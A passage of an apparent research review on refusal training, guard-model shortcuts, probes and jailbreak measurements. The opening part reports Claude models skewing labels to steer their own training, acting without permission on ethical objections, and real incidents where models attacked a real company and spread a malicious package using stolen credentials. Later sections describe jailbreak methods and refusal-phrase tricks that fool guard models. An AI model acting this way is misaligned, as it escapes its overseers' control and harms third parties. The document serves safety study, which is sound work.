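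The researchers then changed the prompt so that developers would train against the other label. The transcripts and the correct answer stayed the same, but the error rate fell to 16.7% for Mythos Preview and 3.3% for Opus 4.8, so the expected consequences had influenced the labels. Under the original prompt, the Claude models gave the wrong label between 4.4% and 26.7% of the time even when they could decline to answer. The comparison with other developers' models is less reliable because the researchers had chosen transcripts about values that Claude models tend to defend.

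Several of these failures have a different motive from blackmail. In the blackmail test, an agent harms someone to protect itself or its goal, and the advice data addresses that temptation directly. In the later scenarios, the Claude models often acted without permission because of an ethical objection. Training a model to reason about ethics could conceivably make this more likely, although the training responses also encouraged it to be open and leave decisions to people. Testing Sonnet 4 in the same scenarios would help show whether the new training made such behaviour more or less common, but Lynch and colleagues tested no Claude model older than Opus 4.5.

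### Failures outside the simulations

In September 2026, Anthropic described four incidents in which some of its models had also taken harmful actions on real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In one incident, Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company, assumed that the company was part of the exercise, and attacked it.

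In the most serious incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository. Fifteen systems installed it, and Mythos 5 used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. The model repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation despite strong evidence that they were real. Before releasing the model, Anthropic had rated its behaviour as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's.

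Anthropic found that a gap in training had probably contributed, though it didn't identify a single cause. It had prepared a few tasks that reward a model for accepting failure when a legitimate obstacle makes success impossible. It left these out of Mythos 5's final training, partly because they seemed to make the model lazy, but now considers that a mistake.

To test the effect of such training, researchers continued training a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through reinforcement learning on a larger and more varied set of alignment tasks. They scored each version from 1 to 10 for biased reasoning, a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way justified carrying on. The average was about 5.2 at the midpoint, 4.1 in the released model and 2.8 in the version with the extra tasks. Because the extra tasks increased both the amount and the variety of alignment training, the result doesn't show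 how much variety contributed.

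## Evidence on whether models learn harm or surface cues

Attack success rates show how often a model refuses, but not why. Researchers look for the reason in two ways. The first is to change a surface cue without changing the meaning of the request or answer, and check whether the model's decision changes. If it does, the cue influenced the decision, though the model may also use a concept of harm. If it doesn't, the test rules out that cue but not others.

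The second way is to measure the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. These can show that a model has information about harm, but to show that the model uses it, researchers also have to alter the activations and see whether its behaviour changes.

### Refusal phrases in guard models

Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, studied guard models that judge whether a chat model's answer is harmful. They found that 10,651 of the 21,286 answers to harmful prompts in the WildGuardMix training data are refusals, all labeled "unharmful". In another training set, GR-Train, only 114 of 19,750 refusals are labeled harmful. A guard model can therefore match the labels on almost all of these refusals by treating refusal phrases as a sign of safety.

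The researchers then inserted a one-sentence refusal into harmful answers and left the rest alone. They tried three refusals and, for comparison, three other sentences, such as a fact about the capital of France. The table shows the share of 282 harmful answers for which at least one of the three sentences changed the verdict from harmful to harmless.

| Guard model | Training data | Refusal added | Other sentence added |
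|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | WildGuardMix | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner-1B | GR-Train | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner-8B | GR-Train | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | Aegis2 | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | Based on Aegis2 | 4.9% | 3.6% |

WildGuard had caught only 67% of these answers before the refusals were added, so the refusals reversed more than half of its correct verdicts. Aegis2's developers had added 5,200 safe answers, including plain refusals, explanations of the danger and offers of other help. That variety may have weakened the shortcut, but the guard models also differ in other ways, and the researchers didn't train the same model on both kinds of data.

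The cue here is more than a keyword. A fragment of a refusal changed 4.6% of WildGuard's verdicts, a complete refusal changed 21.4%, and a complete refusal with an apology changed 37.7%. WildGuard seems to have learned to recognize refusals quite well and to have relied on that instead of judging harm.

Feng, Zang and colleagues also weakened the shortcut without retraining, by switching off 0.7% to 8.6% of the internal components in seven guard models. The average rate of reversed verdicts fell from 16.4% to 3.4%. They chose the components using refusals at the start of an answer, but the fix also worked for refusals in the middle or at the end. However, these tests used the same three refusals that were used to choose the components. Some of the gain may also come from the models flagging more answers in general, because recall rose by 5 points while F1, a score that combines recall with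 precision, barely changed.

### The form of the refusal

Chat models can also pick up shortcuts from the answers they train on. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) took 256 safety examples from Bianchi and colleagues' dataset and divided each answer into a stock refusal and the reasons for it. They trained copies of pretrained models on different versions of the answers, along with 1,024 general instructions. They kept the prompts the same and changed the wording of the reasons as little as possible. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, with dashes for versions missing from the main jailbreak comparison.

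| Training answers | Harmful requests answered (MaliciousInstruct) | Attack success (WildJailbreak) | Harmless XSTest prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, then reasons | 2% | 19% | 39% |
| Refusal only | 2% | 24% | 48% |
| Reasons, then refusal | 4% | – | 60% |
| Reasons only | 6% | 17% | 71% |
| Reasons that name the requested action | 5% | – | 80% |

Removing the stock refusal nearly doubled the share of harmless questions that the model answered. The model also answered slightly more of the openly harmful requests, but jailbreaks didn't succeed more often. It had therefore become better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones, as well as more willing to answer. Mistral-7B showed a similar pattern, with the share of harmless questions it answered rising from 49% to 75% and the share of harmful ones from 0% to 6%.

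Kim and Kim conclude that stock refusals make models rely on superficial cues. This may be because a stock refusal suits any harmful request, so a model can learn to produce it without working out what is wrong with a particular one. The last row supports this explanation. The model answered 66% of the harmless prompts when the reasons referred only to "such a request", compared with 80% when they named the action.

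Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, compared a fixed refusal with a fixed sentence unrelated to the request. Within about 100 training steps, a model learned to reproduce either sentence almost perfectly, even for harmful prompts it hadn't trained on. At the start of training, the changes needed to the model's output layer were also seven to eight times as large for both sentences as for safe answers written for each prompt. The model therefore learned the refusal much as it would learn any constant string, almost regardless of what the prompt asked for.

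The model may still have responded to harm. The training data also contained ordinary instructions, so the model had to learn which prompts called for the fixed sentence. A model that recited an irrelevant sentence after every harmful prompt and no others would be detecting harm very well. The experiment shows that training on a fixed answer only requires the model to learn whether a request belongs to the harmful group. It doesn't show whether the model identifies that group by harm or by vocabulary.

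The researchers also argue that fixed refusals are easier to lose in later training, but their evidence for this is mixed. A Mistral model trained on fixed refusals gave harmful answers 24% of the time, and 87% after further training on harmless data. When the model was trained on the researchers' more natural safe answers instead, the rate rose from 11% to 70%. Both versions got worse by about 60 points, so most of the final difference existed before the further training. In a Qwen model, the version trained on natural answers lost slightly more safety than the version trained on fixed refusals. Training on natural answers led to a clearly smaller loss in only one of three set-ups.

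### Unfinished sentences and the past tense

Kim, Park and Choi (2026), in *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models*, tested models on harmful requests that break off mid-sentence, which encourages a model to complete them. All the models gave harmful responses to these requests more often than to complete questions. When a model did refuse, it often finished the harmful sentence first.

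Kim and colleagues sorted the unfinished endings into nine types and trained a Llama model to refuse requests with three of them. The model improved much on only one of those three. Of the six types left out of training, it improved on one and got worse on most of the others. They suggest that the model learned to treat one distinctive phrase as a cue, while other phrases were too common in harmless text to serve as one.

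However, safety improved more on complete questions than on unfinished prompts, even though all the training prompts were unfinished. Learning only the phrases would not explain the improvement on complete questions. The model may have become better at refusing harmful content in general but still have been unable to stop mid-sentence, which would be an example of the competing objectives that Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt described.

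In an earlier example of a small change in form, Andriushchenko and Flammarion showed in 2024 that models often answered harmful requests reworded as questions about how people had done something in the past. The rewording changes the meaning somewhat, because a question about history can be legitimate. It still exposed a weakness in refusal training, since the answers could contain the same usable information.

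Later experiments measured how much training helps against past-tense attacks. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge for Enhancing Safety*, trained Llama-3.1-8B to refuse direct requests. After training on 800 harmful examples, past-tense attacks succeeded 66% of the time and direct requests 7.5%. With 5,000 examples, the rates were 50% and 3.5%. Training on past-tense examples was more effective in the TRIDENT experiments. Two methods that train a model's internal activations did better still. Past-tense attacks succeeded 21% of the time against the released Llama 3 8B chat model and 2% against versions trained with either method.

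### What a linear probe can show

A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as its input. Researchers record the activations h after the model has read a request, then compute

probability of harm = σ(w·h + b)

where σ converts any number into a probability. They fit the weights w and the constant b to requests labelled harmful or harmless, without changing the model. If the probe then works on new requests, the activations contain information that separates the two groups.

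In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three code-writing models, each on 300 harmful requests with compliant answers. The models then complied with 97.0% to 98.5% of harmful cybersecurity requests from HarmBench. Yet probes on their later layers still separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUC above 0.97, about as well as before the fine-tuning. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

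The fine-tuning therefore changed how the models responded to harmful requests much more than how well probes could detect such requests from the models' activations. This suggests a gap between recognizing harm and acting on it. It doesn't show how large the gap is in ordinary chat models, because the researchers deliberately trained these models to comply. The probes also used requests from a different dataset, so the experiment didn't check whether they could identify the same requests the models answered.

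A high AUC can also mislead about what the activations represent. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate harmful requests in one dataset from ordinary instructions in another. On Llama-3.1-8B, one probe was 99.5% accurate on new requests from the same sources, but it recognized only 29.0% of harmful requests from HarmBench and 41.7% from AdvBench. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on requests from the original sources.

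The researchers then replaced the harmful part of each request with something innocent but kept the sentence structure, for instance turning a question about making a bomb into one about making bread. A probe trained on AdvBench still classified 79% of the innocent versions as harmful. After the researchers paraphrased those versions, it classified 96% correctly, so it had mostly been detecting the phrasing.

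That is a failure of the probe, not necessarily of the model. The harmful and harmless examples came from datasets with different styles, so a probe could separate them by style even if the activations also contained a better signal. The probes in the coding experiment could have the same fault, because their test requests came from the same dataset as their training requests. A more convincing test would fit the probe to requests with similar wording but different intentions, such as the burglar's and the locked-out shed owner's.

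### Recognizing harm and refusing it

Changing a model's activations gives stronger evidence than reading them. Researchers find a "harmfulness direction" by averaging the model's activations on harmful requests and subtracting the average on harmless ones. They then add this direction to the activations while the model processes a new request, a technique called steering.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) reports that models represent harmfulness and refusal along different internal directions. Steering along the harmfulness direction can make a model interpret harmless instructions as harmful, while steering along the refusal direction tends to produce refusals without reversing the model's judgement of harm. According to a LessWrong summary of the work, a model may refuse an instruction that it internally judges harmless. Over-refusal therefore doesn't always mean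 that the model has mistaken a harmless request for a harmful one.

*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured both directions during successful jailbreaks of Llama-3.1-8B, once after the model had read the prompt and again while it wrote the first 32 tokens of its answer.

| Attack | Harm signal after the prompt | Refusal signal after the prompt | Harm signal during the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
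| DAN (a persona) | Present | Suppressed | Strong |
| PAIR (a reworded request) | Suppressed | Present | Strong |
| CodeAttack (a request hidden in code) | Suppressed | Suppressed | Moderate |

The DAN result is what one would expect if the model recognizes harm but fails to act on it. With CodeAttack, the model seems not to recognize the harm until it starts answering. PAIR is harder to explain, because the model complied even though its refusal signal was present, so these signals evidently don't determine the response on their own. The prompt directions also came from comparing AdvBench with ordinary chat data, so differences in style may have affected these directions, as they did the probes.

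The signal during the answer is consistent with the idea behind the ReSA dataset that a disguised harmful request is easier to recognize from the answer it would produce.

Chua and colleagues then trained models to link the two signals. For a harmful prompt, part of the training loss is

max(0, m − cos(h₁, v_harm)) + max(0, m − cos(h₂, v_refusal))

where h₁ and h₂ are activations at the end of the request and just after it, v_harm and v_refusal are the two directions, and m is a target value. The loss is zero only when both signals reach the target. A similar term applies during the answer, and harmless prompts have the opposite aim. The average success rate of four attacks fell to less than a quarter of its original level in both main models, and over-refusal didn't rise. That supports the idea that a missing link was part of the problem, although the training also included ordinary refusals.

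Starting to refuse doesn't guarantee a safe response. Tian and colleagues examined a coding model after harmful fine-tuning. For 32 requests, its initial probability of refusing was at least 90%, but it went on to produce harmful content in 22 of these cases.

### Safe answers that refusal training rarely brings out

Wang, Qin and colleagues asked whether a model that gives a harmful answer to a jailbreak prompt could also have produced a safe one. They sampled up to 128 answers to each prompt and judged the model by the best one. The table shows attack success rates for ordinary refusal training and for their own method, Safety Reasoning with Guidelines. Both used Llama-3.1-8B and the same 5,000 harmful requests.

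| Attack | Refusal training, one answer | Refusal training, best of 64 | Reasoning, one answer | Reasoning, best of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 3.5% | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| User-written jailbreaks | 45.5% | 5.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Self Cipher | 58.0% | 16.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Past tense | 50.0% | 20.0% | 17.0% | 0% |
| Persuasion | 92.0% | 32.0% | 44.0% | 4.0% |

The researchers conclude that the refusal-trained model had enough knowledge about safety but didn't use it consistently. The sampling results are weaker evidence for this than they seem. If a model refuses each time with probability q, the chance that all N answers are unsafe is (1 − q)ᴺ. A model that refused 5% of the time at random would have an attack success rate of only about 4% with 64 samples. To rule out random refusals, the researchers would need to sample answers to harmless requests in the same disguises and check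 that the model refused them less often. An attacker can also sample repeatedly and needs only one harmful answer.

The reasoning results are better evidence. GPT-4o generated the training data by reasoning step by step under guidelines that included checking its own reasoning for safety. Other models discarded answers that ignored the guidelines or failed to refuse. The training prompts then omitted the guidelines, so that the trained model would learn to reason this way without them. The requests were the same as in refusal training, so better coverage can't explain the improvement. But GPT-4o may have taught the model something new about safety instead of only bringing out what the model already knew.

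The effect of extra data also depended on the form of the training answers. Going from 800 to 5,000 harmful requests made three of the four disguised attacks more successful against the refusal-trained 8B model, with the success rate of user-written jailbreaks rising from 31.5% to 45.5%. The larger set also had twelve times as many ordinary instructions, which may have made the model more compliant. When the answers included reasoning, the same increase in data lowered the success rate of all four attacks, and the rate for persuasion attacks fell from 72% to 44%.

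The adaptive attack PAIR still succeeded 68% of the time against the 8B reasoning model and 96% against the refusal-trained one. When the researchers added a guideline to the prompt about staying careful in fictional situations, PAIR's success rate fell to 14% against the reasoning model and didn't change against the refusal-trained one. The reasoning model could evidently apply a principle stated in words, but someone first had to notice that the principle was missing and add it.

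### When a cue absorbs the lesson

In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied when a change in behaviour spreads beyond the training examples. They added alarming keywords to harmless instructions, which made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refuse many of them. They then trained the model to give the original helpful answers, the reverse of corrective training, and tested whether it had also become more willing to answer harmful requests.

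| Keywords added | Training prompts refused beforehand | Harmful requests not refused afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Four at the start | 100% | 17% |
| Four at the end | 94% | 5% |
| Four scattered | 91% | 69% |
| One scattered | 33% | 11% |

The second and third rows use the same keywords and answers, and the model initially refused about equally often in both. When the keywords were always at the end, the model could learn to ignore words in that position. It could not use that rule when the keywords were scattered, and it became less likely to refuse in general. The last row shows that scattering the keywords is not enough to cause this if the model already answers most of the training prompts. Each row comes from only one trained model, so small differences may be due to chance, but the gap between 5% and 69% is probably too large for that.

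The attack figures count any answer without a refusal phrase as a success, so some of those answers may have been harmless. In a second experiment, the researchers rewrote whole instructions and had a judge rate the answers to harmful requests from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (fully harmful). The average was 2.82, compared with 1.13 after training on ordinary instructions and 4.64 after training on openly harmful data.

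If corrective training works the same way, a correction should generalize most when the model initially gets the examples wrong and no simple cue explains the right answers. This would help explain why TRIDENT's difficult prompts worked well. But the evidence comes from weakening refusals, not teaching new ones, so this is an analogy.

The result also suggests a risk in training on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. If the model refuses such a request, training it on a helpful answer teaches it to answer instead of refusing. This may be why adding harmless variants to STAR-1 slightly reduced safety. WildJailbreak mostly avoided this problem, perhaps because it also contained harmful requests in the same style.

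### Teaching a model to ignore the disguise

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) tries to teach models that disguising a request doesn't change the right answer. The main method uses harmful requests that the model refuses when they are stated openly but answers when they are disguised. The researchers record each refusal and train the model to give it to the disguised version, so this is supervised fine-tuning on the model's own answers. They applied several disguises to requests from HarmBench, and between 830 and 1,330 examples per model met the conditions. A second method trains the model to have the same activations for both versions, over the tokens that the two prompts share at the end. These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

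| Training | Attack success, ClearHarm | Attack success, WildGuardTest | Harmless XSTest prompts answered | Harmless disguised prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| The model's own refusals | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |
| An older model's refusals | 11.2% | 13.9% | 82.6% | 87.5% |
| Matching activations | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |

About a thousand examples were enough for a large effect. But the tests mixed familiar kinds of jailbreak with new ones, so the figures don't measure how well the training works on new kinds alone. Training on refusals from an older model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, also worked fairly well, so much of the benefit must come from training on disguised requests, whichever model writes the refusals.

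Every training example also paired a harmful request with a refusal, so the data didn't teach the models when to answer. Over-refusal rose, as it did in the model trained only on WildJailbreak's disguised harmful requests. The share of harmless disguised prompts that Gemini answered fell from 98% to 73%. For Gemma 3 27B, that share fell only from 97% to 89%, while attack success on ClearHarm fell from 76% to 11%.

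Irpan and colleagues left out harmless examples to compare the methods in isolation, and they expect that adding some would reduce over-refusal. Their method could easily produce these examples, because the model's answer to a plain harmless question can serve as the training target for a disguised version. Training on both harmful and harmless disguised questions would come much closer to teaching the model to ignore the disguise.

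Consistency training can spread only behaviour that the model already has. If a model answers an openly stated harmful request, this training would make it answer the disguised version too. The researchers therefore kept only requests that the model refused when they were stated openly. Developers would still need other data to teach the model to refuse a new type of harm that it still answers.

### A concept that safety training only partly reaches

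A model may have a concept of harm from pretraining but have learned to act on it only for the kinds of input that its safety training covered, so the choice between a concept of harm and a lookup is too strict. In the earlier burglary example, such a model would answer the encoded request, as a lookup would, but would classify the same encoded request as harmful if the developer asked it to judge.

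Several results suggest that models had some relevant knowledge that they didn't always use. The harm signal was present when the DAN persona succeeded. The model that Bianchi and colleagues trained without safety data gave safe opinions about hateful claims but argued for those claims when told to. Broomfield and colleagues got more refusals by first rewriting requests in plain English.

This explanation can't account for every failure. A guard model's task is to recognize harm, so when an added refusal changes its verdict, the error is in recognition. MOOD's guard models also failed at recognition when they missed nearly all insecure code. Chat models can fail this way too, as seems to happen when CodeAttack hides a request in code.

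A small dataset may be enough to fix a model that recognizes harm but answers anyway. If the model doesn't recognize the harm, training it on more refusals may only teach it another surface cue. Developers could get a rough idea of which problem they have by asking the model, in a separate conversation, whether the requests it wrongly answered are harmful. The test is imperfect because a direct question about harm may lead the model to think more carefully than it does when answering a request.

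## What tests of finished models show about the gaps that remain

Developers often collect failures from one model and use them to train the next. This works best if both models fail on the same prompts. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* measures how similar the failures are when a developer repeats the whole training process and changes as little as possible.

### Repeating the pretraining

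The researchers started with 75 pretrained models of one billion parameters each, three for each of 25 pretraining datasets. The three models trained on the same dataset differed only in their random seed, which set the initial weights and the order of the training text. The researchers then gave every model Tülu 3's fine-tuning, including its safety data, followed by DPO. They did this twice per model, with the examples in a different order each time, which produced 150 models.

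Each model received 3,212 disguised harmful prompts, 2,000 from WildJailbreak's test set and 1,212 that used human-written jailbreak templates. It answered every prompt 20 times, and the guard model WildGuard identified the refusals. This gave a failure rate for each model on each prompt.

The researchers compared models by the correlation between their lists. The correlation is close to 1 if the same prompts tend to work on both models, even if one model fails more often overall. Rates based on 20 answers are noisy, so even two identical models would score below 1. To correct for this, the researchers divided the raw correlation by √(ρ₁ρ₂), where ρ₁ and ρ₂ measure how consistent each model's rates are between two halves of its answers. For one typical pair of models, the correction raised the correlation from 0.771 to 0.813.

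| What the two models have in common | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Pretraining run and safety data | 0.984 |
| Pretraining dataset and safety data | 0.811 |
| Safety data only | 0.779 |

Reordering the fine-tuning examples hardly changed which prompts worked. A new pretraining run on the same data had a much larger effect, and switching to a different dataset added little to that. The three effects ranked in the same order for all 25 datasets.

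These figures overstate how alike the models are, because nearly any model resists the weakest jailbreaks and fails against the strongest. When the researchers removed the average effect of each template and each request from the results for human-written jailbreaks, the correlations were 0.946, 0.421 and 0.365.

The researchers also repeated one pretraining run twice with its original seed, so the initial weights and the order of the text were identical. Tiny differences in the hardware's calculations still made the runs diverge, and the resulting models correlated at only 0.844 on average. Which jailbreaks work on a model therefore depends partly on chance events in training that developers don't normally control.

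About half of the difference in failures between runs seems to come from how strongly each prompt triggers refusal inside the model. For each prompt, the researchers set one model's activation along its refusal direction to the value from a model of another run. This closed 49% of the gap between how similar failures are in two separate runs and how similar they are in two copies of one run.

### Replacing the safety data

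The researchers then replaced Tülu 3's 110,800 safety examples, about 13% of the fine-tuning data, with the same number from other public datasets, including PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF. Both versions contained 52,123 refusals of harmful prompts, and the researchers did not change the DPO data.

The researchers had predicted that models from one pretraining run would still correlate above 0.811 after the safety data was replaced. The correlation was 0.558, so replacing the safety data had a larger effect on which prompts worked than repeating the pretraining did. Nearly all of this effect was on WildJailbreak prompts.

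| What changed between the two models | WildJailbreak prompts | Human-written jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run | 0.854 | 0.773 |
| Safety data | 0.390 | 0.821 |

This is probably because the removed examples included 49,965 from WildJailbreak, which came from the same generator as the test prompts. On human-written jailbreaks, the choice of safety data mattered slightly less than chance differences between pretraining runs.

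The WildJailbreak examples may not have made these models safer than the alternatives would have. According to WildGuard, the disguised requests succeeded 49% of the time with the original safety data and 25% with the replacement, which the researchers had expected to do worse. But WildGuard often misclassified refusals as answers. Adjusting for the error rates the researchers found by labelling samples by hand gives roughly 26% and 19%, so the difference may be small. The researchers also replaced all the safety data at once, so the result doesn't show which new examples helped.

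### Using one model's failures to correct the next

If a developer listed every attack prompt that works on a model at least nine times in ten, on average 61% of those prompts would work as reliably on a model from another training run with the same data. The list would also miss about 39% of the prompts that work reliably on the new model. The most successful of 91 attack templates was the same for two models from different runs in only 27% of cases, compared with 67% for two copies of one run.

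Most of these changes were moderate, so the old list of attacks is still worth rerunning on a new model, though developers also need to search for new ones. A prompt that worked at least 90% of the time on one model worked at most 10% of the time on the other in only about 0.2% of comparisons. The 10% of prompts that worked best on one model succeeded only about 7% less often on a model from another run. These results show that chance alone can cause differences like those in the Egida experiments, where the most effective attack styles varied between models.

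In this study, reordering the fine-tuning examples changed a model's average failure rate with a standard deviation of 2.1 percentage points, so two models trained on identical data would typically differ by 2 or 3 points. Most experiments on corrective data train only one model on each dataset. If larger models vary as much, many of the small differences in earlier experiments could be due to chance.

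The models in this study were small. The pattern also appeared at 150 and 300 million parameters, but nobody has repeated the experiment with models close to the size of commercial ones. Much more safety training might make large models fail on the same prompts, or it might remove the common failures and leave mainly those specific to each run. The comparison of safety data covered only two datasets and relied mainly on three pretraining runs.

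### The cost of breaking commercial models

Outsiders who can't retrain commercial models can still test them with attacks, as the research nonprofit FAR.AI did with leading models in July 2026. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) report collecting 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources, and combining them at random to make 1,000 attacks. An experienced red-teamer chose another 500 combinations.

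The 360 test requests covered five areas: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosive weapons, and cyberattacks. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in any one area. To reduce the number of tests, the researchers first tried each attack on eight requests per area. If it worked on at least half of them, they tried it on 24 new requests. They then tried the attacks that passed this second round on all 72 requests in the area.

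| Model | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert-chosen attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The $14,000 figure in FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), is a statistical lower bound on the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, if one exists. All the costs are for an attacker who has FAR.AI's tools, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what an attacker would pay.

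The expert's attacks succeeded far more often than the random ones, but mostly against the same weak points. Their success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93 across the ten combinations of area and vulnerable model.

A model could still be vulnerable to an attacker who adapts, even if this test found no universal jailbreaks for it. Timm and colleagues left out methods that revise an attack in response to the model's answers, because running them at this scale would have cost too much. They acknowledge that such methods can be especially effective against the most robust models. They also tested the models without tools, so the results don't cover failures by agents.

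Every model refused almost all openly stated requests about chemical weapons and explosives, and judged almost all of them harmful when asked. A general inability to recognize such requests as harmful therefore probably doesn't explain Grok's and Gemini's failures in these areas, though the models may have failed to recognize the requests once they were disguised.

### An old jailbreak on a new model

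Timm and colleagues adapted public jailbreaks instead of copying them because they expected companies to have blocked the exact prompts. An earlier FAR.AI test had found that companies don't always block them. In May 2026, *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reported that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, refused every openly stated harmful request. However, three fairly simple attacks succeeded between 98% and 100% of the time.

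One of the three was a prompt that someone had posted on social media for attacking the model's predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2. It worked unchanged on every request and took about 15 minutes of effort. DeepSeek could have found this weakness before release by rerunning known attacks. It can't correct copies of the model that people have already downloaded.

DeepSeek's model refused every direct request, so testing only those would not have revealed its weakness to this jailbreak. Models trained only on WildJailbreak's direct requests had a similar weakness, but that doesn't show that DeepSeek left jailbreaks out of its safety data. DeepSeek may have trained the model on some, perhaps even this one, without making it resistant enough.

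### Results since July

Newer models from some of the same companies still fail occasionally. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single attempt, of one or several messages, gets past a model's safeguards. In reports from November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra's rates were 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons, and Gemini 4 Neon's were 5.7% and 6.2%. These rates aren't comparable with FAR.AI's counts of universal jailbreaks, because a universal jailbreak has to work on most requests in an area.

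If attempts were independent, an attack with a 1.4% chance of success would have about a 51% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, because an attacker may learn from failures or keep repeating an approach that can't work.

Gray Swan also ran a public contest that month in which 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to break 26 models. About 2.8% of the attempts succeeded, and roughly a quarter of the participants succeeded at least once. The success rate ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Participants could change their approach as they went, so the contest complements FAR.AI's fixed attacks.

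### Why these tests can't isolate the effect of training data

A commercial model's safety training is usually only one of several defences. One classifier may check the user's prompt before it reaches the model, another may check the answer, and a monitor may read the model's reasoning. A company can also suspend accounts that keep sending harmful requests. A harmful answer reaches the user only if every defence fails:

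attack success rate = P(prompt passes) × P(model complies) × P(answer passes)

Each probability here applies to attacks that got past the earlier defences. Suppose one company's model complies with 40% of the attacks that reach it, but its classifiers together let through 5% of otherwise successful attacks. Another company's model complies with 2% and has no classifiers. Both systems have an attack success rate of 2%, so an outsider who sees only the final answers can't tell which company has the better safety training.

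The comparison between Grok 4.5 and the earlier Grok 4.3 has this problem. The expert found ten universal jailbreaks for biological weapons against the older model and none against the newer one. In the other four areas, the expert found about as many against the newer model as against the older one, or more. This could mean that training on biological examples did not generalize to other weapons, or that the company had added a classifier for biology, which wouldn't be expected to help elsewhere.

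Differences between types of harm are just as ambiguous. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, reported that breaking safeguards took five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. More training examples about biology could produce that difference, but so could stricter classifiers. Davies credited improvements in safety to engineering investment, not to more intelligent models.

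Timm and colleagues think the strongest results come from more than a year of work on layered defences. They point out that Anthropic introduced its classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and OpenAI introduced layered defences with ChatGPT Agent that July. Their explanation is plausible, but they didn't test the same models with the classifiers switched off, so they can't show how much of the protection came from training.

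A model is easier to test without its surrounding defences when its weights are public. *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) is a December comparison of how well models refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. It tested open-weight models locally, without safety classifiers, and closed models through their developers' services. An open-weight model may therefore score lower than a closed one because it lacks these extra defences, even if its safety training is just as good.

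Even without the classifiers, measuring the effect of corrective data requires comparing two versions of a model that differ in little besides that data. Repeating the comparison on several pretraining runs would show whether the result depends on the run.
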